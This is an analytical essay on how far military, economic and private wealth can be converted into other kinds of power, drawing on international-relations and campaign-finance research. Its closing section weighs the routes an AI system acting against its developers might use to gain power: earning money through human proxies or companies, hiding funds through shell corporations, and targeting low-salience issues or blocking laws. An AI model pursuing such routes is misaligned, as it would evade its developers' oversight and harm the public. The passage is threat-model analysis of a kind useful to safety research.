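A better test would be a state that is militarily strong but weak in most other respects, such as North Korea, where the evidence is mixed. Its weapons have not given it much say in world trade. But in 1994 it agreed to freeze its nuclear programme in return for a promise of fuel oil and two power reactors from the United States and its partners. That bargain, which later collapsed, converted military potential into economic goods.

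### How much of the dispute is about words?

Baldwin and Art can disagree about whether force is fungible without disagreeing about any event, because fungibility is a matter of degree and they judge it by different standards. If historians could show that Saudi Arabia had made certain economic concessions only because of American protection, Baldwin could still say that force has low fungibility, because he compares political resources with money. Art could agree that force is far less fungible than money but maintain that it is fungible enough to matter to a great power.

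Scholars also define power differently, and so disagree about whether trading protection for concessions counts. Baldwin includes rewards as well as threats, so under his definition it does. Knorr treated power as something that harms the target by restricting its choices, so his definition would exclude the case of an ally that gladly gives up a naval base in return for protection. Anyone who uses Knorr's definition will find fewer cases in which force carries over to other issues, even in the same historical record.

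Other parts of the dispute would remain even if the two sides agreed on terms. Nobody has established how much more allies concede because they are protected, or whether the protector could have bought the same concessions for less. Baldwin's observation that most states settle most of their disputes without using or threatening force does not decide the matter, because on Art's account protection can influence a negotiation in which nobody makes a threat. It would be more informative to compare countries that rely on the other side for their defence with similar countries that do not, in similar negotiations.

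## What do studies of states show about moving power between issues?

South Korea relies on the United States, but not the European Union, for much of its defence, and it negotiated trade agreements with both at about the same time. The political scientist Daniel Drezner compared the two agreements and found them much alike, although the United States should have got the better deal if protection earned better terms. The United States and the European Union each did better on the exports they cared about most. Reason (2013), an American magazine, quotes Drezner's conclusion that the security relationship brought the United States no "asymmetric economic gains".

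The comparison is useful because the same country made the concessions both times. But it covers only one pair of agreements, and the United States may have used its influence over South Korea on something else, such as the terms for keeping troops there.

### Does military primacy pay?

Drezner's wider review, *Military Primacy Doesn't Pay (Nearly As Much As You Think)* (2013), covers three ways being the strongest military power might make a country richer. Private investors might prefer the safest place for their money. Protected allies might contribute resources toward their protection. Or the dominant power might keep the world peaceful and open to trade, and gain from this at least as much as everyone else.

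Drezner found little support for the first benefit. Investors respond to a country's military strength, but only up to a point well short of primacy. Allies gave economic favours when there were two superpowers, but trade and investment followed security ties less closely when there was only one. This fits the idea that a protector can get more from its allies when they have more to fear. The evidence was best for the third benefit, an open and peaceful world economy, but military strength played only a supporting role and helped mainly when the country also led economically.

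These results concern the value of additional force to a country that already has a great deal, and Drezner explains them by diminishing returns. A country with no military might lose far more trade than the United States would lose by cutting its defence budget.

Other scholars disputed this conclusion, and Maass, Norrlof and Drezner (2014) debated it the following year in *Correspondence*. A reply to Drezner, summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative, credits military primacy with benefits including foreign investment, the dollar's role as the global reserve currency and bargaining leverage. The disagreement is hard to settle because the United States has led the world in both wealth and arms since 1945, so it is impossible to tell from its history alone which of the two produced the benefits.

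### Does trade dependence decide alliances?

The same difficulty affects research on transfer in the other direction, from economic strength to security. In the 1940s the economist Albert Hirschman argued that Germany had used its market to gain influence over the small states of south-eastern Europe. A country that sells much of its output to one buyer fears losing that buyer, and its exporters lobby for friendly relations. But Germany was also rearming, which gave its neighbours other reasons to be friendly. By most estimates its military spending rose by more than 700 per cent between 1933 and 1935.

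Ross (2019), in *On the fungibility of economic power*, looked for countries that depended on a great power's market without also being militarily vulnerable to that power. He found none in European history but three in East Asia. In 2014, Malaysia, Singapore and Australia all sold heavily to China, but the American navy still dominated the waters around them. Ross chose 2014 because it came after the peak of Chinese growth, so any effect of China's market should have been visible by then.

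| Country | Exports to China, % of GDP | Exports to next market, % of GDP | Chinese military pressure nearby | Security policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 16.5 | 4.2 (Japan) | Low | Closer to the United States |
| Singapore | 12.1 | 4.7 (United States) | Low | Closer to the United States |
| Australia | 5.8 | 2.9 (Japan) | Low | Closer to the United States |
| South Korea | 12.2 | 5.0 (United States) | High | Some accommodation of China |
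| Taiwan | 32.9 | 11.8 (United States) | High | Some accommodation of China |

(Elsewhere in the article Ross puts Taiwan's dependence at nearly 25 per cent and South Korea's at nearly 15, which does not change the pattern.)

All three countries he tested moved towards the United States as their sales to China grew. Malaysia received 15 to 20 American naval visits in 2005 and more than 30 in 2013. Singapore agreed to host four American warships. Australia agreed to take American marines, and in 2012 shut the Chinese firm Huawei out of its domestic communications network. Much as Hirschman would have predicted, mining executives personally urged Australia's foreign minister, Bob Carr, not to antagonise China, but he resisted their advice.

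Ross concludes that market power alone cannot decide a small state's alignment. There are only three cases, and American protection was available in all of them, so a more cautious reading is that dependence on China's market did not outweigh that protection. The dependence may still have had smaller effects, since each country might have gone further without the trade. Ross accepts that stopping a state from doing something takes less power than making it change course. Taiwan's dependence, for example, might be enough to deter a declaration of independence but not to bring about unification.

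Later events in Australia support him. In 2020, after the Australian government called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19, China restricted imports of Australian barley, wine, coal and other goods. It did not restrict iron ore, because its steel mills needed it. Australia did not give way, and the next year it joined a pact with the United States and Britain to acquire nuclear-powered submarines.

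Ross also suggests that military power is more fungible than economic power, but his own cases cover only half of that comparison. For the other half, the claim that force secures economic cooperation, he relies on Art, and Drezner's findings make that claim doubtful.

### What explicit bargains achieve

In Ross's cases, China mostly had a general advantage in the background, whereas in deliberate linkage a government ties one particular concession to another. In *Linkage Diplomacy*, Davis (2009) found that Britain used such linkage in both directions during its alliance with Japan from 1902 to 1923. Britain gave Japan favourable economic treatment to strengthen the alliance, and it used the alliance to get better terms in tariff talks, where British business had more say.

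In the clearest episode, Japan planned to raise its tariffs shortly before its alliance with Britain was due for renewal. The British ambassador warned the Japanese prime minister that the tariffs were making the alliance unpopular in Britain, and that his government would have to take this into account. Japan still raised its tariffs overall, but gave British merchants better treatment than it had first proposed. Britain therefore used the alliance to get a partial trade concession from Japan, which wanted British support for its position in Korea and Manchuria.

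Musgrave (2010), in the unpublished paper *Entangling Alliances*, accepts most of this account, but his explanation emphasises the leader's power to decide which issues come up together, while Davis's emphasises pressure from legislatures and business. He shows how a package can succeed where separate deals would fail. For example, if a legislature blocks any movement on trade and a foreign government blocks any movement on security, both may accept a package in which each gains more on one issue than it loses on the other.

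His main example is a dispute over Japanese textile exports. President Nixon wanted Japan to limit them because southern mill owners had supported him politically. The Japanese prime minister, Eisaku Sato, had publicly promised to recover Okinawa, which American forces had occupied since the Second World War. In 1969 Nixon linked the return of Okinawa to limits on textiles, using a secret channel between Henry Kissinger and Sato's envoy. Sato promised restraint on textiles that November but could not get Japan's textile industry to accept it. Japan did not sign a textile agreement until 15 October 1971, the deadline Nixon had set, and the Senate approved the return of Okinawa that November.

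The transfer worked, but it took nearly three years and strained relations between the two countries. Nixon told aides that textiles in themselves were "not at all" worth it. Okinawa may be only part of the reason it worked, because the White House also kept threatening new tariffs and had put a surcharge on imports in August 1971.

Musgrave compares this case with two in which the United States did not link security to trade. Taiwan was also sending more and more textiles to America and depended on American protection. When the Treasury secretary suggested threatening to withdraw troops, Nixon refused, because he was secretly preparing to open relations with mainland China, which mattered more and which a quarrel over Taiwan's defence could have wrecked. Canada ran a growing trade surplus with the United States, but Kissinger saw "no way of dissociating from" the Canadians on security. The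 United States would have to defend North America in any case, so it could not threaten to withhold protection. Its military superiority was therefore no use in either trade dispute.

Musgrave picked these cases partly because Nixon's tapes and Kissinger's telephone transcripts record so much of the reasoning, so they are better evidence of how linkage works than of how often it works. Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, studied how often it works. He searched diplomatic histories for European alliance talks that failed and added them to an existing database of signed treaties. He then matched talks in which someone offered trade concessions with similar talks in which nobody did, and compared how often each kind ended in an alliance.

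Between 1860 and 1945, trade offers made talks between states 36 percentage points more likely to end in agreement. Historians may not have recorded some offers in talks that collapsed, and allowing for this lowers the largest plausible effect to 23 points. The doctoral thesis *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation* adds that states between two rivals were invaded less often if their alliances included trade provisions.

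This is the best statistical evidence that an economic resource can obtain a military commitment, but it rests on very few offers. Of the 308 negotiations from 1815 to 1945 in the full set, only 20 included an economic offer, 12 of trade and eight of aid. Governments may also have offered trade mainly when they most wanted an agreement, and matching can only partly correct for this. Before 1860, when few governments valued free-trade agreements, trade offers seem to have made agreement less likely, rather than more likely as in later years, although the sample is too small to put much weight on this.

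### How often do sanctions work?

Sanctions are the most common way states try to use economic strength on other issues. *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) describes a steep rise in the number of programmes in force, from about 200 a decade earlier.

The success rate for sanctions that scholars quote most often comes from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, a study by Gary Hufbauer and three colleagues whose third edition appeared in 2007. They judged 70 of 204 episodes successful, or 34 per cent. They scored each episode from 1 to 4 on how far the target did what the sanctioning country wanted, and on the same scale for how much the sanctions contributed. An episode counted as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more, which required at least 3 on both. The success rate was about half for modest goals, such as the release of a prisoner, and about a fifth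 for stopping a military adventure.

An earlier edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* counted 40 successes in 115 cases of economic sanctions. Robert Pape re-examined them in 1997 and accepted only five, a success rate of about 4 per cent. He argued that force or the threat of force had decided the outcome in 18 of the other 35. In eight the target had not conceded, six were ordinary trade disputes, and three were unclear.

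Much of the gap between 34 and 4 per cent arises because the researchers asked different questions. Hufbauer's group asked whether sanctions made a substantial contribution, and Pape asked whether they worked without force. Pape's question is the right one for deciding whether money can replace an army. Hufbauer's is closer to what a government needs to know if it has both and is deciding whether to use its money as well.

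Neither rate includes threats that worked before any sanctions were imposed, so both are weighted towards stubborn targets. Sabatini and Isard (2025) point to the difficulty of coordinating enforcement across countries and government departments, which means some sanctions fail because firms and officials never fully apply them.

Baldwin's more basic objection to the whole debate is that a success rate means little without the costs and the success rates of the alternatives. In an invented example, a concession is worth 100, sanctions have a 30 per cent chance of obtaining it and cost 10, and an invasion has a 60 per cent chance and costs 70. The expected net gain is 20 from sanctions and minus 10 from the invasion, even though the invasion is twice as likely to succeed. An analyst also cannot simply use diplomacy's overall success rate for comparison, because governments tend to impose sanctions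 where diplomacy has already failed.

### Control of a hub

Some economic leverage depends less on the size of a country's market than on the country's position in a network. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman called this *weaponized interdependence* in a 2019 article. Banks, for example, want to use the messaging system that most other banks use, so one system carries most of the traffic. A government with legal authority over such a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut someone off, which they call the chokepoint effect.

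The United States has used SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries most international payment messages, both to gather information and to cut off an adversary. It obtained SWIFT's data after the attacks of September 2001 to trace terrorist money, and in 2012 the European Union, under American pressure, made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks. Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in 2015, although an oil embargo was also hurting it. To use a hub like SWIFT in these ways, a government also needs suitable laws and agencies. Farrell and Newman argue that the United States could watch much of the world's internet traffic but was less able to use the internet as a chokepoint, because its institutions were not designed for that.

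A hub gives strong leverage, but only over those who use it. That leverage may also weaken as states exercise it. Russia and China have both built their own payment systems, and cutting many Russian banks off from SWIFT in 2022 did not end the invasion of Ukraine.

In the 2025 trade conflict between the United States and China, the United States had the leverage of a large market, and China had control over a key supply. American tariffs on Chinese goods reached 145 per cent in April, and Chinese tariffs on American goods reached 125 per cent. China, which processes about nine-tenths of the world's rare-earth supply, also began to require export licences for seven rare-earth metals and the magnets that contain them. The United States was importing less than $200 million of rare-earth metals and compounds a year, a trivial sum in trade between the two countries. But carmakers cannot easily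 do without the magnets, and Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week in May.

Both governments cut their tariffs that month. In the autumn the United States extended its export restrictions to companies owned by blacklisted Chinese firms, and China announced much wider controls on rare earths. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed a truce in South Korea on 30 October. China obtained a ten-point cut in tariffs and a one-year suspension of the new American export rule. The United States obtained a one-year suspension of the new rare-earth controls, though not of the April licensing requirements, and Chinese promises to buy soybeans and to act against the chemicals used to make fentanyl.

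Each side therefore used its leverage mostly to remove measures the other had just imposed. China did get relief from an American export control that Washington had justified on security grounds, so its chokepoint had some effect outside trade. But Trump said Taiwan had not come up.

The United States also used its tariffs against third parties. In March 2025, Chatham House reports, it announced a 25 per cent tariff on countries that bought Venezuelan oil, using access to the American market as a form of sanction. But in February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind many of the administration's tariffs did not authorise tariffs. The administration turned to a different law, which allows them for only 150 days without a vote of Congress. The president could therefore use access to the American market less freely, although the market was as large as before.

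Being less dependent on a rival is itself valuable in such disputes. Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2025) use a model of trade and diplomatic bargaining to estimate that growing American dependence on Chinese products and markets raised the cost of disputes between the two countries. Their model suggests that reducing this dependence through tariffs may bring geopolitical benefits, but also creates a security dilemma.

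### Can one number predict who wins?

If resources were highly fungible, a single total of each country's resources should predict who wins most disputes, whatever the issue. The usual index combines a state's shares of the world's population, city dwellers, steel production, energy use, soldiers and military spending. In *The Power of Nations* (2018), Michael Beckley objected that this index measures gross resources and ignores what a country must spend on feeding, policing and defending its own people. China had an enormous economy in the nineteenth century but lost repeatedly to Britain and Japan.

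Beckley proposed multiplying a country's GDP by its GDP per head to measure its power. Suppose country A has 400 million people and a GDP of $400 billion, and country B has 40 million people and a GDP of $200 billion. A's GDP is twice B's, but its GDP per head is $1,000 against B's $5,000, so B's score is two and a half times A's. Beckley tested the measure on disputes and wars over roughly two centuries, and its scores matched the winners more often than either GDP alone or the usual index did.

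Beckley's result is some evidence for fungibility, since a crude measure of surplus wealth helps predict the outcomes of many different contests. But those contests all involved the use or threat of force, so the result suggests that wealth helps states win military disputes and is little evidence of whether the same wealth would win an argument over fishing rights. Many of his predictions also failed.

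Robert Carroll and Brenton Kenkel found in 2019 that the standard measure of relative strength, based on the usual index, was barely better than guessing at predicting how military disputes end. When they used a computer to find better ways of combining the same figures, the predictions were about ten times as good. So the resources matter, but adding them up with fixed weights loses most of the information. This is what one would expect if a soldier or a ton of steel is worth different amounts in different contests.

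### Which transfers work, and at what loss

The best-supported transfer is from wealth to armed force, which even scholars who doubt that economic power can determine alliances accept. A state that already has the industry can make this conversion quickly. Ross reports that Germany built no military aircraft in 1933, 840 in 1934 and 1,823 in 1935. But the conversion is usually slow. In 2014, after 35 years of nearly 10 per cent annual growth, China still could not challenge the American navy near Singapore or Australia, and only a third of its warplanes were modern.

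Explicit bargains between issues come next, and can work when one side holds something specific that the other badly wants and could really withhold it. Governments in Poast's data seldom tried such bargains, which suggests that few negotiations meet both conditions. The Okinawa deal shows that even a successful bargain can use up a lot of time and goodwill. Control of a hub acts faster and can do great damage, but it works on fewer targets and encourages them to find another supplier.

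There is much weaker evidence that a large market will change a country's alliances without an explicit bargain, or that extra military strength will earn better trade terms. It is also easier to turn money into military strength than to turn it back. A government that has bought a fleet will recover very little of the money by selling the ships.

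## How far can private wealth be turned into political and coercive power?

Private wealth is the best case for convertibility, because its owner can spend it on almost anything without asking a parliament or an ally. But while a government can tax its people to raise an army, a private person has to buy power, often from people whom the law forbids to sell it, and the state usually has far more soldiers. If even the very rich get poor value for the money they spend on laws or armed men, owners of less convertible resources will probably do worse.

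### Tullock's puzzle

The economist Gordon Tullock asked in 1972 why there was so little money in American politics. Campaigns spent about $200 million at the time, which at a normal rate of return would have brought donors at most $300 million in benefits, while federal spending and regulation were worth hundreds of billions. If donations bought policy, companies were passing up very high returns by donating so little.

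Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003) showed in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* that the gap was still there three decades later. Defence contractors and their employees gave $13.2 million to candidates and parties in 2000, when the government's defence procurement contracts were worth about $134 billion. Companies and unions gave through political action committees (PACs), which collect voluntary donations from managers or members. Legal limits did not hold donors back, since only 4 per cent of PAC gifts to congressional candidates were at or near the $10,000 maximum. The average gift was $1,700, and 40 per cent of the 500 largest American companies had no PAC.

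The economist Thomas Stratmann estimated that a $3,000 donation from the sugar industry made a House member almost certain to vote for sugar subsidies in 1985. The subsidy passed the House by 267 votes to 146, and he estimated that it would have failed 203 to 210 without the donations. At $3,000 each, the 64 extra votes cost $192,000, for a subsidy worth more than $5 billion to the industry over five years.

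A model that Tullock published in 1980 shows how odd these figures are. Two rivals spend x and y to win a prize worth V, and the one who spends x wins with probability

p = xʳ / (xʳ + yʳ)

where r measures how strongly spending affects the odds. If both sides choose the most profitable amount, each spends rV/4. When r is 1, spending twice as much as a rival makes the odds two to one, and a $5 billion prize should draw $1.25 billion from each side. For $192,000 to be the sensible amount, r would have to be about 0.00015. Doubling one's spending would then raise the chance of winning from 50 per cent to about 50.003 per cent. So either the sugar producers spent absurdly little or their donations hardly affected the result.

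Ansolabehere and his co-authors think that donations mostly don't buy policy, and that people donate for much the same reasons they spend money on other things they enjoy. About 21 million Americans gave an average of $115 each in 2000, and few of them can have been calculating a personal return. Donations rise with income and, as a share of the economy, had not grown appreciably in a century. Only one in four earlier studies supported the idea that donations buy legislators' votes. A congressman from a sugar-growing district will probably support sugar whether or not the industry pays him, which would make a donation look far more effective than it was. When Ansolabehere and his co-authors controlled for unobserved differences between legislators and between their constituents, they found little relationship between money and votes.

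This explains small donations well, but large ones less convincingly. It also leaves out lobbying, where returns can look enormous. A 2009 study of a one-off American tax break on foreign profits estimated that the companies that lobbied for it saved $220 for every dollar they spent on lobbying. But an average return is weak evidence of what the next dollar would buy, since a second lobbyist may add almost nothing to the work of the first.

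Court rulings in 2010 also changed the law, allowing committees known as super PACs to raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Outside groups spent $3.2 billion on the general-election races for Congress that had been called by mid-November 2026, according to *Did the money win?* (2026) by PaidForPolitics, a site that compiles official filings. Without adjusting for inflation, that is slightly more than all candidates and parties raised for the 2000 elections.

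### Access, votes and laws

Donations seem to make it easier to get a meeting with a member of Congress or senior staff. In an experiment that Kalla and Broockman describe in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, a liberal campaigning organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. It told some offices, which the researchers chose at random, that the attendees were donors, and told the rest that they were constituents. The member of Congress or the chief of staff met the attendees in 12.5 per cent of the offices that knew about the donations, and in 2.4 per cent of the others.

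Random assignment makes this much better evidence than a correlation between donations and votes, but the difference rests on only about a dozen meetings. Seven out of eight offices offered no one senior, even to donors. Kalla and Broockman point out that these were ordinary donors the offices did not know, and expect big donors to get access far more easily.

Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, tried something similar with freedom-of-information requests to city governments in five states, and found no evidence that donors got better treatment. The two results may be consistent, because officials have a legal duty to answer a records request, whereas a congressman has limited time and must choose whom to see.

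Winning votes from the public with money is harder. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 field experiments in which campaigns contacted some voters and not others, and added nine of their own. Their best estimate is that contact has zero effect on whom people vote for in a general election. Contact did change votes when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign worked hard to identify persuadable voters. It also had an effect when it came long before the election, but that effect faded. Contact worked better in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't follow their party.

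Most of these experiments tested visits, calls and letters, so they are weaker evidence about television. They also measured the effect of a little more campaigning in races that already had plenty, and a candidate with no money might still do very badly. In the exception for persuadable voters, the scarce input was information about which voters were open to persuasion. One group, Working America, ran early experiments to identify them. In one state, Kalla and Broockman report, this gained it 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than it would have got by choosing voters from polls, experience and intuition.

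The best-known evidence on whether the rich get the laws they want comes from a 2014 article by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They examined 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether the government adopted each one within four years. When they considered the views of people on middle incomes, the views of people at the 90th income percentile and the positions of major interest groups together, the estimated influence was 0.76 for the affluent, 0.56 for interest groups and 0.03 for people on middle incomes. A proposed change had about an 18 per cent chance of adoption if one in five affluent people supported it, and about a 45 per cent chance if four in five did.

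Critics re-examined the same data. Omar Bashir noted in 2015 that the model explains only about 7 per cent of the variation in which proposals succeeded, and that middle-income and affluent people agree so often that a regression has trouble separating their influence. Peter Enns argued that, because they agree so often, a government that listened only to the affluent would still give middle-income people much of what they wanted. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found in 2017 that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the proposals. The affluent got their way on 53 per cent of those and middle-income people on 47 per cent.

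The critics have probably shown that the coefficient of 0.03 is too low to take literally. Counting majorities has its own weakness, since it treats a disagreement of 51 to 49 like one of 90 to 10. The bigger problem for the question of convertibility is that the affluent in the data were not very rich. A household at the 90th percentile had an income of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, which is not enough to buy a senator's support. Such people may get their way on policy because they vote more often or because legislators come from the same background, and neither would be a case of turning money into power.

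### Musk's experiment

The case of Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, comes closer to testing what a very large fortune can do. He spent about $290 million on the 2024 elections, mostly to help Donald Trump, according to El Cronista's *Worst investment ever* (2026). Trump won and put Musk in charge of an effort to cut government spending and staff, which gave him influence over agencies that regulated his companies.

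Musk's support for Trump is probably the most impressive conversion of money into political power in recent American history, but Trump held the power and let Musk use it. Musk left the government at the end of May 2025. When the two men quarrelled in public a few days later, Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies. It is also impossible to know whether Trump would have lost without Musk.

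Musk had meanwhile tried to decide an election directly. His groups spent more than $20 million on the race for a Wisconsin Supreme Court seat in April 2025, and he handed out two $1 million cheques at a rally. His candidate, Brad Schimel, lost by about ten points. According to ABC News' *Musk still plans a major role in midterm elections despite loss*, people close to the operation said they had expected an uphill battle, and Democrats concluded that campaigning against Musk by name helped them.

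The midterm elections of November 2026 went even worse for him. He gave $486 million, more than anyone else, according to the latest official filings, summarised in Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (2026). Only two of the 40 candidates he had backed with at least $100,000 won. At least $215 million went to support Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate in Texas, who got just under 43 per cent of the vote. Musk said afterwards that he would probably have spent less if he could "rewind the clock".

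Musk did not fail for lack of money. Barrett (2026), in *Elon Musk's record $474 million election bet backfires in Texas*, calculates that an earlier count of his spending was about 0.05 per cent of his wealth, equivalent to $200 for someone with $400,000. He could have spent ten times as much, but it is hard to see what another two billion dollars would have achieved in Texas, where the spending had already produced a backlash and given Paxton's opponent a line of attack. In Dahl's terms, p₂ is the chance that Paxton would have won without the money. If that chance was already close to zero, M could not have been very negative, but it may not have been positive either.

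Large donors often give most where their side is in trouble, so a bad record does not prove that their money was useless. Across all outside groups, only 44 per cent of the general-election dollars that PaidForPolitics tracked backed the winner, yet the side with more outside money won 230 of 332 races. The figures differ because a few expensive defeats made up much of the spending. Neither figure isolates the effect of money, because donors tend to back likely winners and voters that year were angry about prices and the war with Iran.

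Defeat also created political risks for Musk's businesses. Democrats in Congress have promised to investigate them. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, beat a man to whom Musk had given $5 million, and she will inherit an office that oversaw more than $1.6 billion in tax incentives for his companies.

### The AI industry's committees

Two networks of super PACs with opposing views on AI regulation spent more than $110 million on the same elections. Leading the Future, whose donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light national rules, while Public First wants stricter ones. Public First's main committee had raised $80 million by September, half of it from the AI company Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

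Leading the Future's candidates won much more often than Public First's, but many of them had safe seats and would have won anyway. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates for Congress won, with two races still uncalled when NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) appeared. Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, and ten of its 17 candidates won. A committee allied with Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to save Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, whose seat was in danger, but she lost (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, 2026).

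The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, the lead sponsor of the state's AI safety law, and committees that favoured regulation spent more than $19 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher by 39 per cent to 35, with most votes counted. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* points out that spending on the two sides was more even than this, because the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had put at least $10 million behind Lasher. Bores had also started well behind. A prediction market gave him a 10 per cent chance when Leading the Future entered the race and 31 per cent the day before the vote. In Axios's *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), an ally of Bores said the attacks had made him a serious candidate.

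Even if the attacks did defeat Bores, they did little to change the district's position on AI. Lasher had co-sponsored the same law, and in his victory speech he said he would not take his cues from AI companies on either side. The Republican Byron Donalds accepted more than $2 million in advertising from Leading the Future in his campaign for governor of Florida, then supported the kind of state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. A donor in this position can only decline to give next time, because an explicit sale of an official decision is bribery and no court will enforce it.

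The cryptocurrency industry has done better. Its super PAC, Fairshake, spent nearly $200 million on the 2024 elections, including more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost. The following year, Congress passed a law the industry wanted on stablecoins, which are digital tokens with a fixed value in dollars. An article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026) treats this as the model for AI companies. But few voters had strong opinions about stablecoins, whereas two-thirds of voters in a 2026 exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good. Money seems to work best on questions the public ignores. Brown won a Senate seat again in 2026, partly by campaigning on unease about data centres.

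Money is also more useful for stopping a law than for passing one. A bill has to get through the House, the Senate and the president, and most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to reach a final vote. A Leading the Future spokesman made the same point about the 60 votes, NDTV Profit reports. A donor who wants to stop a bill needs at most 41 senators, and does not need the House or the president, so Leading the Future's election losses do not show that it will fail in Congress.

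### When the rich have soldiers

Politicians who disappoint a donor risk little more than losing his next donation. Armed men would give him a stronger hold over them, but he would then be competing with the state in the use of force. Three recent cases from Russia and China show how quickly the state can win that competition.

Mikhail Khodorkovsky used his wealth in politics successfully under one Russian president and disastrously under the next. In 1995 the government was short of cash, and his bank obtained control of the oil company Yukos for about $300 million in an auction that the bank helped to run. He and other tycoons then financed President Yeltsin's re-election. By 2003 he was the richest man in Russia and was funding opposition parties under a much stronger president, Vladimir Putin. Armed agents arrested him that October when his plane stopped in Siberia. The government claimed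 billions in back taxes and forced the sale of Yukos's main production business, which ended up with a state oil company. Khodorkovsky spent ten years in prison.

Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese internet company Alibaba, did not go into political opposition, but in October 2020 he gave a speech in Shanghai criticising financial regulators and accusing Chinese banks of thinking like pawnshops. Ten days later the authorities halted the initial public offering of his payments company, Ant Group, which would have been the largest ever, raising about $37 billion. Ma disappeared from public view for almost three months. Regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion the next year, and by 2023 he had given up control of Ant.

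Unlike the other two, Yevgeny Prigozhin had an armed force. His mercenary company, Wagner, had tens of thousands of men, with tanks and artillery. In June 2023, when the defence ministry tried to bring these men under its own contracts, he seized a military headquarters in southern Russia and sent a column towards Moscow. His men shot down several aircraft during the advance, but he called it off within about a day in return for a promise of safety. Two months later he died in a plane crash, and Western officials generally assume that the Russian state killed him.

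Prigozhin's army, Wagner, was less private than it looked. Putin said after the mutiny that the state had paid Wagner 86 billion roubles, about a billion dollars, in a single year. The state had also let Prigozhin recruit in prisons and had supplied ammunition, and he complained loudly when it ran short. He had used money and connections to gain command of a force that he could not have kept supplied without the state. His mutiny still shows that a force dependent on the state can be very dangerous to it for a day or two.

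All three men lived under authoritarian governments, and they are famous because they fell. Many other Russian and Chinese billionaires kept quiet and kept their money. In a country with independent courts, a government would find it much harder to take a company from a critic. But the courts, police and land registry that protect the critic's property are also parts of the state.

The political scientist Jeffrey Winters makes this protection the centre of his history of the rich, *Oligarchy* (2011). He defines oligarchs as people rich enough to use their wealth to defend their fortunes and position, and he sorts oligarchies largely by who does the fighting. Medieval barons were warring oligarchs, who each kept armed men and defended their own land. In ruling oligarchies, such as those of Rome or Venice, the rich governed together and kept one another in check. In a sultanistic oligarchy,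 such as Indonesia under Suharto, one ruler controls the force and protects the others as long as it suits him. In a civil oligarchy, such as the United States, the rich have given up their weapons and the law protects their property. They use their money mostly to pay lawyers and accountants to keep their taxes low.

In this account, the rich lost their private armies partly because they got something better in exchange. A baron could turn rents into soldiers much more easily than Musk could, but he also had to, because his neighbour could do the same. How easily wealth converts into force therefore depends on who else has force, and it can change even if money itself does not.

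Private wealth can be turned into military power far from a strong state, much as it could before strong states existed. The English East India Company, a trading firm with shareholders, had an army of about 200,000 men in India at the start of the nineteenth century, roughly twice the size of Britain's. But it operated under a charter that Parliament could change, and after the Indian rebellion of 1857 the British government took over its territory and troops.

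People who buy armed force also risk having it used against them. Milan, then a republic, hired the mercenary commander Francesco Sforza in the 1440s to fight Venice. He changed sides, starved Milan into surrender and became its duke in 1450.

### Earning the money first

Some accounts of how an AI system could gain power begin with it making money. The physicist Max Tegmark opens *Life 3.0* (2017) with a story in which a small team's secret AI first earns income from small online jobs, then makes films and designs products through companies the team sets up. The profits pay for news channels and political campaigns, and the team eventually controls the world. Even if a system could earn that much, some of the later purchases are much more plausible than others.

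Ordinary goods and services are easier to buy than political or coercive power. An AI system with a few million dollars could rent computers, hire contractors and order laboratory work, as any company can, and none of the evidence above suggests that this would fail. Somebody else would have to hold the money, because no country's law lets an AI system own property. In Tegmark's story, the human team holds it. A system acting against its developers would have to find a person or set up a company to act for it. Whoever controlled the money could then keep it, or a bank could freeze the account.

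Buying political power looks much less promising. Musk was famous, owned a social network and had more money than such a system could probably earn unnoticed, but he still could not get his candidate elected in Texas. The system would do better to spend on an issue few voters care about, as the crypto industry did, or to block a law rather than pass one. Hiding the source of the money may be easier than it sounds. According to an Intercept analysis summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026), Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, though a campaign-finance watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

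The cases of Khodorkovsky, Ma and Prigozhin are a more doubtful guide to what an AI system could do, because the state could physically find each man and each challenged the government openly. An AI system might spread its money over hundreds of accounts and avoid any public challenge. But an army is hard to hide, and anyone selling weapons in quantity has reason to ask who the buyer is. Secrecy therefore helps most with small, ordinary purchases, which confer little power by themselves. To gain control of a country, the system would have to combine those purchases into something that a government could not seize or outspend once it noticed. The system's ability to design such a thing would matter more than how much money it had.

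## Why do AI risk arguments treat intelligence as the resource that produces all others?

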